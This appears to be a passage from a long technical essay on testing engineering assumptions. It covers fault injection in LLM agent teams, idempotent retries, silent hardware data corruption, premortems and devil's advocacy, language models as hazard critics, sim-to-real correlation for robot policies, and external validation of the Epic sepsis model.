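The ratio separates tolerance from general ability, but it can rank agents differently from how an operator would. An agent whose accuracy falls from 40% to 36% gets 0.9, while one that falls from 90% to 72% gets 0.8, although it completes twice as many tasks. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. That conclusion is about an overall reliability score, in which fault tolerance counts for one ninth. The rest covers properties such as whether an agent behaves the same way twice and whether its confidence matches its results.

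### Whether the agents notice

Three more studies inject other kinds of faults. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) disturbs the tools of agents that do small jobs such as booking a flight or closing a support ticket. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) damages the messages that agents in a team send one another. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) interrupts actions that change a record.

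| Study | Design | Main result | Did the agents notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iannillo and colleagues | 2 models, 25 tasks, 450 runs with the fault mix | Average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 | They reacted to errors but treated permanent ones as temporary |
| Gupta | 2 older models, 20 tasks, 1,280 runs in all | Agents recovered from 73 of 99 faults | The count covers only faults that produced an error message |
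| Zhou and colleagues | 3 models, 100 tasks, 15,882 runs with a fault | 80.2% of these runs failed | In 20.7% of failures with full records, nothing reacted at first |
| Xu | 96 recorded model responses, 7,513 trials on each of two platforms | 117 of 200 interrupted actions took effect more than once without safeguards, and none with them | Not tested, because the responses came from before the faults |

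The agents with broken tools received the error messages but misread them. Iannillo and colleagues examined the written reasoning of the larger model in the planning framework. The model usually assumed it had formatted its request wrongly, so it changed a detail and tried again, or switched to a similar tool. In the examples, it never recognized that the fault was permanent. In another framework, an agent looking up car prices wrote that all three of its tools had denied access and that it could stop, but it kept trying until it ran out of turns.

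Gupta's agents faced easier faults, since many went away on a second attempt. The agents used Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-4o. A program checked the final state of the calendar or order, which is more reliable than having a language model judge the result. A simple design that alternates between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while a more elaborate one that also reflects on its failures recovered from 35 of 52.

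Gupta concludes that agents handle timeouts best and rate limits worst, where a rate limit means that a service temporarily refuses further requests. Agents passed 98.75% of runs with timeouts and 93.75% of runs with rate limits. With 80 runs for each type of fault, that is 79 successes against 75, a difference that could easily be due to chance. His figures for the overall effect of faults are inconsistent. He reports that faults lowered reliability by 7.5 to 10 percentage points, but the pass rate with mixed faults was 96.25%, less than one point below the 96.88% he gives for undisturbed runs.

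In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, incomplete content was the hardest fault to notice. They call a failure silent if the work continues after the fault, without an immediate rejection or stop, and then fails. When a message was readable but lacked some of its required content, 76.2% of failures were silent, compared with 26.3% when the content was altered. No failures were silent when the evidence for a decision never arrived or missed its deadline, because the next agent had nothing to work with and the run visibly stalled. Injecting only crashes and timeouts therefore tests just the faults that are easiest to detect.

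The share of wrong answers must be lower than the 80.2% failure rate, because in many tasks a run counted as successful only if the expected evidence arrived along with the right answer. In one example, the final answer was correct, but three pieces of evidence had gone missing on the way and the agent that should have checked them accepted the message. This run counted as a failure, which is reasonable if somebody has to rely on the evidence later.

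### Another route for the same information

Zhou and colleagues also compared three ways of organising a team. In one, the message passes down a chain from a planner to a worker, a verifier and a final decision-maker. In another, a supervisor gives the worker its task and receives the evidence back. The third is the chain with an extra branch that carries the worker's evidence directly to the decision-maker. When faults were injected, the branched team succeeded in 53.0% of runs, and the other two succeeded in 3.3% and 3.2%.

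That large gap partly reflects where the researchers put the faults. Five of their six fault conditions affected the point where the worker hands over its evidence, which the extra branch bypasses. When they dropped or altered a message before the branch began, the three designs differed by less than one percentage point. The comparison shows that a second route helps if it avoids the fault, but not that the branched design is better in general.

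A second route also does little against silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of the chain's runs and 16.6% of the branched team's. The branched team failed far less often overall because the branch removed many of the obvious failures, so silent ones made up 51.6% of its failures, compared with 18.6% of the chain's.

Replacing the model helped much less than adding a branch to the team. On the same 1,408 faulted cases, a different model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of the failures, while the extra branch rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%. The model study by Iannillo and colleagues points to the same conclusion. However, the researchers compared only a few models in both studies, and the placement of the faults favoured the branch.

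Agents can fetch some lost information again. In one set of website administration tasks, the researchers deleted a tool's reply while the agent was still browsing. In 82 of 110 runs with one model, the agent later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 all failed. Once browsing had ended, the agent did not go back for the data in any run. In a smaller experiment, resending messages and ignoring duplicates fixed the failures caused by lost and repeated messages, while checking the evidence and fetching a fresh copy fixed those caused by incomplete and altered ones. Neither measure fixed the failures that the other did. When the researchers damaged every route, including the fresh copy, all 18 runs failed despite both measures.

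### Actions that may already have happened

An agent can safely retry a request that only reads information, but retrying one that changes something can do harm. Suppose the coding agent asks a database to add a charge to a customer's account, and the connection breaks before the reply arrives. If the agent repeats the request, the customer may pay twice, but if it assumes the first request worked, the customer may never pay.

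The usual protection is idempotency, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. The agent's software gives each action a fixed identifier, and the database ignores a second request with the same identifier. Xu tested this in a system that also records each action before sending it. After a crash, the system queries the target to find out what happened, a step Xu calls reconciliation. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, three simpler versions of the system each produced repeated effects in 117 trials, while the full version produced none.

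When Xu switched off reconciliation but kept the identifiers, no action took effect twice. But in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the system couldn't determine whether the action had gone through. An agent in that state can't report success or safely move on to a step that depends on that action.

The type of action also matters. In further trials where the reply came late or not at all, the simpler versions always repeated an alert or a ticket update. They never repeated a state change, because the target checked its current state first and rejected the second request. In a first attempt at these trials, Xu did not record whether the faults had actually occurred, so he had to class 500 trials on each platform as unknown.

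On a Windows machine, the full version of the protection completed 3 actions per second, compared with about 21 for the simplest version. It also did not mark an action as finished without a stored record, so when Xu made the storage fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The work is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Xu built both the system and its target, and the thousands of trials reuse 24 invented cases, so the results are better evidence of how the mechanisms work than of how often they would fail in practice.

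### Processors that compute wrong results

All these faults begin outside the model, but the hardware that runs it can also cause errors. Google and Meta have both reported processors in their data centres that sometimes return a wrong result without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. A network message carries a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, so the receiver can detect damage in transit. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted network packets, they recorded no case in which an agent accepted altered content. But if a processor makes a mistake before it calculates the checksum, the checksum matches the wrong result and the receiver detects nothing.

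Engineers can imitate such errors by flipping single bits. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. If the highest exponent bit flips in a weight of 0.5, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which will probably ruin the model's output so badly that anyone would notice. If the sign bit flips, the weight becomes −0.5. Each of the other 14 flips gives a number between 0 and 1, which looks like an ordinary weight. A check for extremely large values would therefore catch only one of the 16 possible errors.

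An error during training can spread, while an error when the model is answering a question may affect only that answer. Suppose 1,000 processors each calculate how much to change a weight, and the software applies their average. If 999 of them correctly calculate 0.001 and a faulty one calculates 1, the average is about 0.002, twice what it should be. Every copy of the model receives this change and keeps it after engineers have removed the processor. To undo it, they need to know when the fault began and go back to a version saved before then.

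A useful injection test measures how soon anybody would notice a fault. Engineers can alter one processor's results slightly and see whether their checks raise an alarm. The most direct check is to repeat some of the calculations on a second processor and compare the results. Repeating every calculation would double the amount of computation, so they would normally check a sample. They need to make both processors add numbers in the same order, because rounding can otherwise make the results differ slightly even when both processors are healthy.

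### Whether such tests prevent failures

The best evidence that this kind of testing prevents failures comes from conventional software. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data on many machines. They read the reports, logs and code for each failure, and reproduced 73 of the failures. They classed 48 of the 198 as catastrophic, meaning that they affected all or most users.

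In 92% of the 48 catastrophic failures, the software detected and signalled a non-fatal error, then handled it wrongly. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have revealed the fault in 58% of the failures. In 35%, the mistake was obvious from reading the code, because the handler was empty, only wrote to a log, shut down the whole system for almost any error, or contained a programmer's note to finish it later. In another 23%, the handler was so wrong that any test that ran it would have exposed the problem, and a tester can run it just by making the preceding operation fail.

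The coding agent's developers may have written instructions for handling a failed search without ever making a search fail. Forcing a search to time out once would show whether those instructions work.

Yuan and colleagues already knew each fault when they judged whether a test would have found it, which is easier than finding it beforehand. Their sample of 48 failures is also small. Even if it is representative, the 95% margin of error on the 58% is about 14 percentage points either way, and 21 of the failures came from one of the five systems. As a more practical check, they wrote a program that looks for the obvious mistakes and ran it on nine systems. Developers fixed or confirmed 143 of the problems it found. This shows that such mistakes were still common in well-tested software, but it doesn't show how many failures the repairs prevented.

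Later work has mostly measured whether fault injection finds weaknesses that researchers have planted. Kikuta and colleagues set up a web server that would never restart after a crash, and an online shop in which one component had no spare copy. Their automated system found and repaired the first weakness in all five runs and the second in four out of five, for less than a dollar per run. Neither this experiment nor the agent studies tracked whether tested systems failed less often in operation.

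The systems that Yuan and colleagues studied had already undergone random error injection, which missed the 198 failures they examined. One reason is that 77% of the failures needed more than one event, and in 88% of those the order mattered. In one case, a user uploaded a file, then added to it, and then an operator started another machine. The first two steps left an outdated version number in a queue, and the third stopped the system from copying the data. All three events are routine, and the testers had no reason to try them in that particular order. Injecting one fault at a time would miss this failure, and random combinations would seldom produce the right order. The number of machines was less of an obstacle, since 98% of the failures could occur with three or fewer.

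## Red-teaming the assumptions

Sensitivity analysis and falsification vary only what the environment model contains, and fault injection tries only the faults someone has listed. A person who knows where the system will operate may be able to name something missing from both the model and the list. Engineers therefore also ask people to attack the assumptions by arguing that a statement in the model is false or that the model omits something important.

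A critic has to name what is missing from the list, because people allow too little for it when they are given only a line for anything else. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a 1988 experiment in which Dubé-Rioux and Russo gave managers in the hospitality industry a fault tree, here a diagram of the possible causes of a problem, with six of the twelve causes in one branch removed. Managers who were aware of the missing causes should have assigned the probability of those causes to the last category, "all other", but they assigned very little to it.

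In AI, red-teaming usually means attacking a model's outputs, for example by looking for prompts that make a chatbot give dangerous instructions. Red-teaming the assumptions means testing what a system's design takes for granted about its environment. Suppose a hospital wants software to rank emergency patients by urgency, and requires that anyone in immediate danger see a doctor within 10 minutes. A nurse types in the patient's complaint, age, pulse, temperature and blood pressure, and a model trained on three years of the hospital's records returns a rank from 1 (most urgent) to 5. A red team could attack the outputs by typing in unusual descriptions of heart attacks until one got a rank of 5. To attack the assumptions, it would ask whether the nurse has measured the blood pressure by the time the model needs it, which it can do before anyone has written the software.

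### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts use a key assumptions check to examine a conclusion that most of their colleagues already accept. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND Corporation study (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), describes a CIA paper that used one.

The CIA's analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. They weighed the evidence for and against each one, noted missing information, and considered what would follow if the assumption was wrong. They also looked for signs that it had once been correct but no longer was. An appendix recorded, for each assumption, their confidence in it, any dissenting views, and how much the judgment depended on it.

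Searching for outdated assumptions is especially useful when a team reuses old designs or old data. The Ariane engineers had good evidence for their assumption about horizontal velocity, but all of it came from Ariane 4. Similarly, the hospital's model may not be ready even though it ranked 95% of past patients correctly. If a walk-in clinic next door treated most minor injuries during those three years and has since closed, the waiting room will now be fuller than the records suggest, with a different mix of patients.

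### Assumption-based planning

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for long-range military plans. Planners list a plan's assumptions and concentrate on those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it false during the period the plan covers.

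For the hospital, "two nurses are always at the triage desk" is both load-bearing and vulnerable, because measurements fall behind with only one nurse and staff shortages are common. "The emergency department stays open this year" is load-bearing but hardly vulnerable. "Patients can read the colours on the waiting-room screen" is vulnerable, but the hospital could manage without it.

For each selected assumption, the planners choose a signpost, an observable event that shows the assumption is becoming less safe. At the hospital, this might be the third night in a month with only one nurse. They also plan two kinds of action. Shaping actions, such as a contract with an agency that supplies nurses at short notice, help keep the assumption true. Hedging actions, such as training staff to rank patients by hand, prepare for its failure. Shaping is not always possible. The hospital cannot prevent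 a flu epidemic, for instance, so it can only hedge against one.

### The premortem

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed and looks for the causes. The psychologist Gary Klein described the procedure in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone independently writes down reasons for the failure. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until all the reasons have been recorded. The manager then uses the list to improve the plan. In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) also have the participants judge which failures are at all likely.

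When people write individually, they can mention problems they would normally withhold out of politeness or for political reasons. In *The premortem*, Collins recounts one of Klein's examples, in which a military team was developing algorithms for planning air campaigns. A previously silent member wrote that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve this but had been reluctant to mention it. Someone in the room therefore already knew that an assumption about the low-level environment was wrong.

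Suppose the hospital's project manager announces that, six months after launch, a patient with a severe infection has died after waiting four hours with a rank of 4. The team might produce these reasons:

| Who gives the reason | Reason for the failure | Assumption behind the design | What the team finds and does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night nurse | On crowded nights we measure blood pressure 40 minutes after arrival | Measurements exist when the model ranks the patient | The software fills in an average value. It will now withhold the rank and call a nurse |
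| Emergency doctor | Patients with chest pain did well in the past because a cardiac team saw them at once | The records show how ill patients were on arrival | The records contain no comparable patients who waited. Everyone with chest pain will still go straight to the cardiac team |
| Receptionist | If a patient speaks little English, I just type "unwell" | The complaint describes the symptoms | 6% of the records have such an entry. The desk gets a telephone interpreter |
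| Ward manager | Once the screen shows a rank, nobody looks at the patient again | Staff notice when a waiting patient gets worse | The team can't check this before launch. Ranks will expire after 30 minutes |
| Technician | The wireless network fails in the waiting room | The nurse's tablet stays connected | The longest failure last year took 40 seconds. No change |

The nurse's reason would be hard to find in the test data, because somebody had eventually filled in the blood pressure in every record. A systolic pressure of 80, which can indicate shock, might reach the model as 130 in real use. This would happen mostly on crowded nights, when a wrong rank leads to the longest wait.

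The doctor's reason reveals a structural error in the model, which has no input for the care past patients received. Suppose 10% of patients with chest pain would deteriorate if they waited, but only 1% deteriorate with immediate care. Because past patients received immediate care, the records show only the 1% rate, so the model learns that chest pain is fairly harmless and assigns these patients to wait.

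The technician's objection was a false alarm. Every reason on such a list is a hypothesis that the team has to check, which can take a lot of work when the list is long.

The team also needed people who knew the work. War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* argues that the key assumptions check, as a generic method, doesn't teach analysts how another political system works or how reports reach their desks. Similarly, the developers of the triage model could have followed Klein's steps correctly and still not known when nurses measure blood pressure.

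### Devil's advocates and red teams

A devil's advocate is a group member assigned to argue against the plan, whatever they really think. The advocate studies the plan, presents the strongest case against its assumptions, and lets the others answer the criticism or revise the plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critic must also propose an alternative. The CIA has used a related exercise in which two teams develop competing hypotheses. Artner and colleagues reviewed a paper based on one such exercise and thought readers should have learned from it whether the analysts really disagreed and which events would show that one side was right.

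Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) criticises the idea of assigned dissent. It argues that people want the stimulation of dissent without the conflict and dislike that come with it, so they ask somebody to pretend. A pretended objection is easier to dismiss because the team knows that the devil's advocate would have objected to any plan. After answering the objection, the team may also feel that it has dealt with the matter.

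An independent red team consists of people outside the project, who have less reason to protect it. They need access to the design documents and the operators, and the right to report to someone other than the project manager. From 2002 to 2007, Miller led an external red team that reviewed concepts and strategies for the US Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The team did about two dozen reviews and, by his account, always learned something new from a premortem. However, the team was judging its own work, and learning something new is a low standard.

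### More objections

The experiments on these techniques measured separately whether people listed more objections, became less confident or made better decisions. Most of them concern the first two results, but advocates often treat all three as the same.

The most familiar figure, 30%, comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Klein wrote that imagining an event as having already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". According to Collins, the researchers found that people gave about 30% more reasons when they treated the event as certain than when they treated it as possible. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were good.

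The claim has changed further as others have repeated it. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study of a health centre, describes the 30% as a gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* describes it as a 30% chance of identifying them correctly.

A longer list of reasons helps a team only if it includes a real problem the team would otherwise have missed. Suppose a team normally lists 10 reasons, of which 2 are real problems. With 30% more, it lists 13. If still only the same 2 are real, the team just has three more items to check.

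In a later experiment that did assess quality, Gallop and Bischoff (2016, summarised by Collins) randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team learned either brainstorming or the premortem, then had 45 minutes to examine a plan for adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. Senior faculty members scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored above 70 on both scales. They were also better at finding the surprising risks that people had missed in the real project behind the scenario. This last result is the most relevant to environment assumptions because the researchers could compare the teams' lists with what actually happened, but it comes from one scenario and about 20 teams.

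Practitioners report similar benefits. EFCOG, an association of contractors for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems conducted over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility, and said they had greatly improved the project teams' ability to identify risks. But the reviewers wanted to recommend the practice they were assessing.

### Lower confidence

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 influenza. The students worked under five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. Collins reports that the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

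Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident. A team that is 90% sure of each of its plans should become less sure if only 60% of them work, but if 90% work, lowering its confidence makes its judgment worse. The students' plan never went into effect, so there is no way to know which level of confidence was right, or whether their solutions justified the recovery in their confidence. Klein was also testing his own method.

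*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. Some participants made predictions about basketball play-offs or fantasy football, and others set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining a success. It also made people more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. People who did a premortem were no more likely than the others to act to improve their results.

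Engineers looking for environment assumptions want people to think of outside causes such as the weather, even though blaming the weather is often an excuse for someone with a health goal. But a team may treat an outside cause as a reason to do nothing, when it could redesign the system to tolerate the cause or monitor for it. Gandhi's participants worked alone on personal goals and predictions, so the result may not apply to a team reviewing a design.

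Teams may also find many problems without changing their plans. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams with 68 members during a year-long project. On average, a team listed 17.8 different reasons their project could fail and 16.7 ways to prevent or reduce the problems. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complex, with too many levels or branches, yet few teams simplified their designs. Every team did a premortem, so the study can't show what they would have done without one.

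### Better decisions

Devil's advocacy has more support than the objections to role-playing might suggest. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk likewise write in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that, in past research, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both improved group performance compared with approaches that relied on experts and involved no conflict.

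Artner and colleagues are less favourable, citing academic studies in which a devil's advocate did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the explanation they already preferred. Both accounts can be right, because an advocate may improve judgments on average and still make groups more confident in their existing views when they find the objections easy to answer.

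There is also some evidence that real disagreement helps. De Dreu and Weingart mention work by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey, who found that teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion than when they had agreed. A manager who wants criticism of a design should therefore look for somebody who already doubts it, such as the night nurse, and assign the role only if no such person is available.

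Evidence about the results of premortems is thinner. In the torpedo experiment, the panel judged that the premortem teams had made more effective changes to the plan, but nobody carried out the changed plans. In a more practical test, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, half with a premortem and half with the standard military review. They committed fewer fouls with the premortem, and their planning and execution took no longer. Both results are encouraging, but the samples were small and the tasks were far simpler than running an AI system in a hospital.

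Intelligence agencies have used structured techniques widely without finding out whether they improve accuracy. In a pilot study, Artner and colleagues reviewed 63 intelligence documents, 18 of which visibly used at least one technique. They judged that these 18 generally considered a broader range of outcomes. The others tended to assume that current trends would continue, and one relied on a crucial assumption that the reviewers thought open to challenge. But analysts chose when to use a technique, and they may have chosen subjects where several outcomes were already easy to imagine. The reviewers also knew which documents used a technique, and they did not check whether the forecasts came true.

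The few earlier experiments they list had mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one of two experiments and made little difference in the other. In 2004, the Mitre Corporation tested a method in which analysts compare several explanations and try to disprove each. The method reduced the tendency to favour evidence for one's own view only among people with no background in intelligence. Philip Tetlock found in two experiments that developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. The practical lesson for engineers from Tetlock's result is that a premortem is a way to find things to test, and that the vividness of an imagined failure is a bad guide to how likely it is.

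All this evidence comes from decision research, project management and intelligence work. The participants criticised plans and forecasts, and none of the experiments measured whether challenging an AI system's assumptions made it fail less often.

### Language models as critics

A language model can serve as a critic, either in place of a person or in addition to the team. It can list fifty reasons for a failure in a minute, without the fear of offending colleagues that can hold people back. Its users still have to find out how many of the reasons are real and how many important ones are missing.

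The simplest test compares the model's list of hazards with one from human analysts. Suppose nurses and engineers agree on 20 hazards for the triage software. The model lists 50, of which 12 match hazards on the human list, so its hit rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Some of the other 38 may be real hazards that the people missed rather than false alarms, so reviewers should mix the two lists and judge every item without knowing where it came from. At 10 minutes each, reviewing the 38 unmatched items alone would take more than six hours.

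Past accidents offer a firmer standard, as in the blind studies of System-Theoretic Process Analysis. But if a language model's training data included a report on the accident, the model may repeat the reported cause instead of working it out. Organisers can avoid this by using an unpublished accident or one that happened after the training data ends.

Running the same model twice doesn't provide a second analyst either, because the two runs will probably find many of the same hazards. A more useful measure is how many real hazards the model adds to those the team found by itself. The team has to write its own list first to measure this. Writing it first also helps because people who start with the model's list may overlook whatever is missing from it, as the managers did with the shortened fault tree.

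## Measuring how well test results predict real-world results

Every test environment itself rests on the assumption that systems that do better in it will also do better in real use. Engineers can test this assumption by running several systems in both settings and comparing the scores.

### Ranking and level

Suppose the makers of the parcel robot have five versions of its software. They run each version through the same deliveries in a simulator and on real streets, and record the share that succeed.

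| Version | Success in the simulator | Success on real streets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 71% |
| B | 92% | 64% |
| C | 88% | 55% |
| D | 83% | 47% |
| E | 79% | 38% |

The correlation across systems measures whether the versions that score higher in the simulator also score higher on the street. The usual formula is Pearson's:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the scores of version i in the simulator and on the street, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. An r of 1 means the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. For the five versions, r is 0.999. The gap in level, x̄ − ȳ, is about 33 percentage points.

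The simulator therefore works very well for picking the best version but poorly for judging whether any version is good enough. If the company requires 80% of deliveries to succeed, four versions meet that requirement in the simulator, but none do on the street.

Robotics researchers often also report the mean maximum rank violation, explained in *SimFoundry* (2026), which measures how much harm a wrong ranking would do. For each system, they find the others that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, take the largest difference in real success between it and any of them, and then average these differences over all the systems. If the simulator had swapped A and B, whose real scores differ by 7 points, the result would be (7 + 7 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 2.8 points, usually written as 0.028.

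### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues compared simulated and real results for Habitat, a simulator for robots that navigate buildings. They set up three arrangements of cardboard obstacles in a laboratory and scanned each arrangement into the simulator. Nine navigation models then made the same 45 journeys in the real room and in its simulated copy. The real journeys took 40.5 hours and the simulated ones less than a minute.

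When the simulator's settings were close to those of a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the models succeeded on nearly every simulated journey, while their real success rates varied widely. A second score, which also rewards short routes, had a correlation of 0.60, and the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

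One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the simulator counted the straight line between the start and end of the slide as the distance travelled, even if that line passed through the wall. The models had learned to use this as a shortcut, but the real robot stopped when its bumper touched something.

The researchers then tried the simulator with sliding on and off and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting, with no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, and reduced the wrongly ordered pairs to 5. It also brought the nine models' average route score closer to the real-room average of 0.57, from 0.67 in the original simulator to 0.52 in the tuned one.

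These improvements are probably somewhat overstated, because Kadian and colleagues used the same nine models to choose the settings and to measure the result. With only nine models, the estimates are also imprecise. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval is −0.55 to 0.75 for the first correlation and 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. Turning off the simulator's random movement error improved its predictions even though real robots do move imprecisely, which suggests that the simulator modeled this error wrongly.

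### Reconstructed scenes

Many newer robots run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models are meant to work in many places, so testing them properly on real robots takes a long time.

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, build a simulated copy of a place from a few minutes of video, usually in less than an hour. They compared four policies in six real scenes and their copies, running each policy 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in its copy. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9 across the scenes and was 0.81 in the worst one. With only four policies, a correlation of 0.9 in a single scene would be weak evidence, because its confidence interval runs from −0.45 to nearly 1. Similar correlations in six scenes are less likely to be due to luck.

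An older simulated benchmark, Libero, was much worse at predicting the same policies' real-world performance. Nearly all of them scored between 90% and 95% on it, although some did well on the real robot and others did poorly. The policies' error in predicting recorded human movements was also a poor predictor of real-world performance.

Such an error measure can also seem to predict success better than it does. Longer training tends to reduce the error and raise the success rate, so the two may correlate across models even if the error gives no information beyond the length of training. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes how to check for this by recalculating the correlation among models with equal training budgets.

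How well test results predict real-world results also depends on what the engineers want to predict. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real robot arm, using five policies, nine tasks, 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. The researchers changed one aspect of the tasks at a time and calculated the correlation between simulated and real results for each kind of change.

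| What changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and image quality | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Positions of objects | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.81 | Not tested | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.79 |

VLA-Arena predicted almost perfectly how well the policies would handle reworded instructions, but it was nearly useless for predicting the effect of lighting changes. New positions did the most damage in VLA-Arena, while unfamiliar objects did the most damage on the real robot, so an engineer who relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on the wrong weakness. The difference between 0.73 and 0.79 is too small to matter, because each real success rate comes from about 45 trials and could be off by up to 15 points.

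Policies trained on real images can fail in a simulator because its images look slightly unfamiliar. Both groups of researchers therefore gave the policies extra training on simulated examples. In REALM, this raised the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. But with 20 examples per task, the policies' relative weaknesses in simulation matched their real-world ones less well than with no extra training, probably because the policies had adapted too closely to the simulator. Jain and colleagues also found that too much of this training lowered the correlation.

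### Generated video

Some simulators use a video model to generate the images a robot's cameras would record after each movement, instead of calculating physics. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested eight of Google DeepMind's policies this way and ran more than 1,600 real trials for comparison. The simulated trials ranked the policies correctly but underestimated their success rates. Simulated episodes lasted only 8 seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the videos.

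Other video simulators err in the opposite direction. Both simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks easier than they were in reality. According to *ProWorld* (2026), one reason is that the model generates false interactions that hide a policy's failures. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that ordinary video models tended to turn failed grasps into successes, although it compared them with a physics simulator instead of a real robot. Because the direction of the error varies between simulators, engineers can't correct for the gap in level between simulated and real results with a standard discount.

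The reported correlations are often very high. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 for eight policies, which rose with the number of trials. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies. In that test, the video model received each policy's sequence of movements, so the policies never had to react to the generated images. This made the test easier, because a policy that reacts to a faulty image can make the next one worse.

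A simulator's technical settings can also change how it ranks policies. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some simulators ranked two policies in the wrong order when they used only two computing steps to generate images. An engineer who speeds up a simulator therefore has to compare its results with real-world results again.

A small number of real trials can correct the level. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate is

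average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

The first average covers all simulated scenes, and the second covers a random sample of scenes that the engineers also try for real. Suppose a robot succeeds in 82% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In a random sample of 50 of them, it succeeds in 80% in simulation and 62% in reality, a drop of 18 percentage points. The estimate is therefore 82 − 18 = 64%. This method reduces the number of real trials needed only if the simulator tends to get individual scenes right. If its successes and failures are unrelated to the real ones, the correction is so uncertain that the simulated runs add nothing.

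### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Hospitals face the same problem when they buy a model that someone else developed and tested. External validation means testing the model on patients from a place that was not involved in its development.

The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic, warns hospital staff about patients who may develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using it when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

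*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* notes that Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Wong and colleagues found 0.63. According to NHLBI, a US government health institute, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays in that study, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%) even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the alerts were correct.

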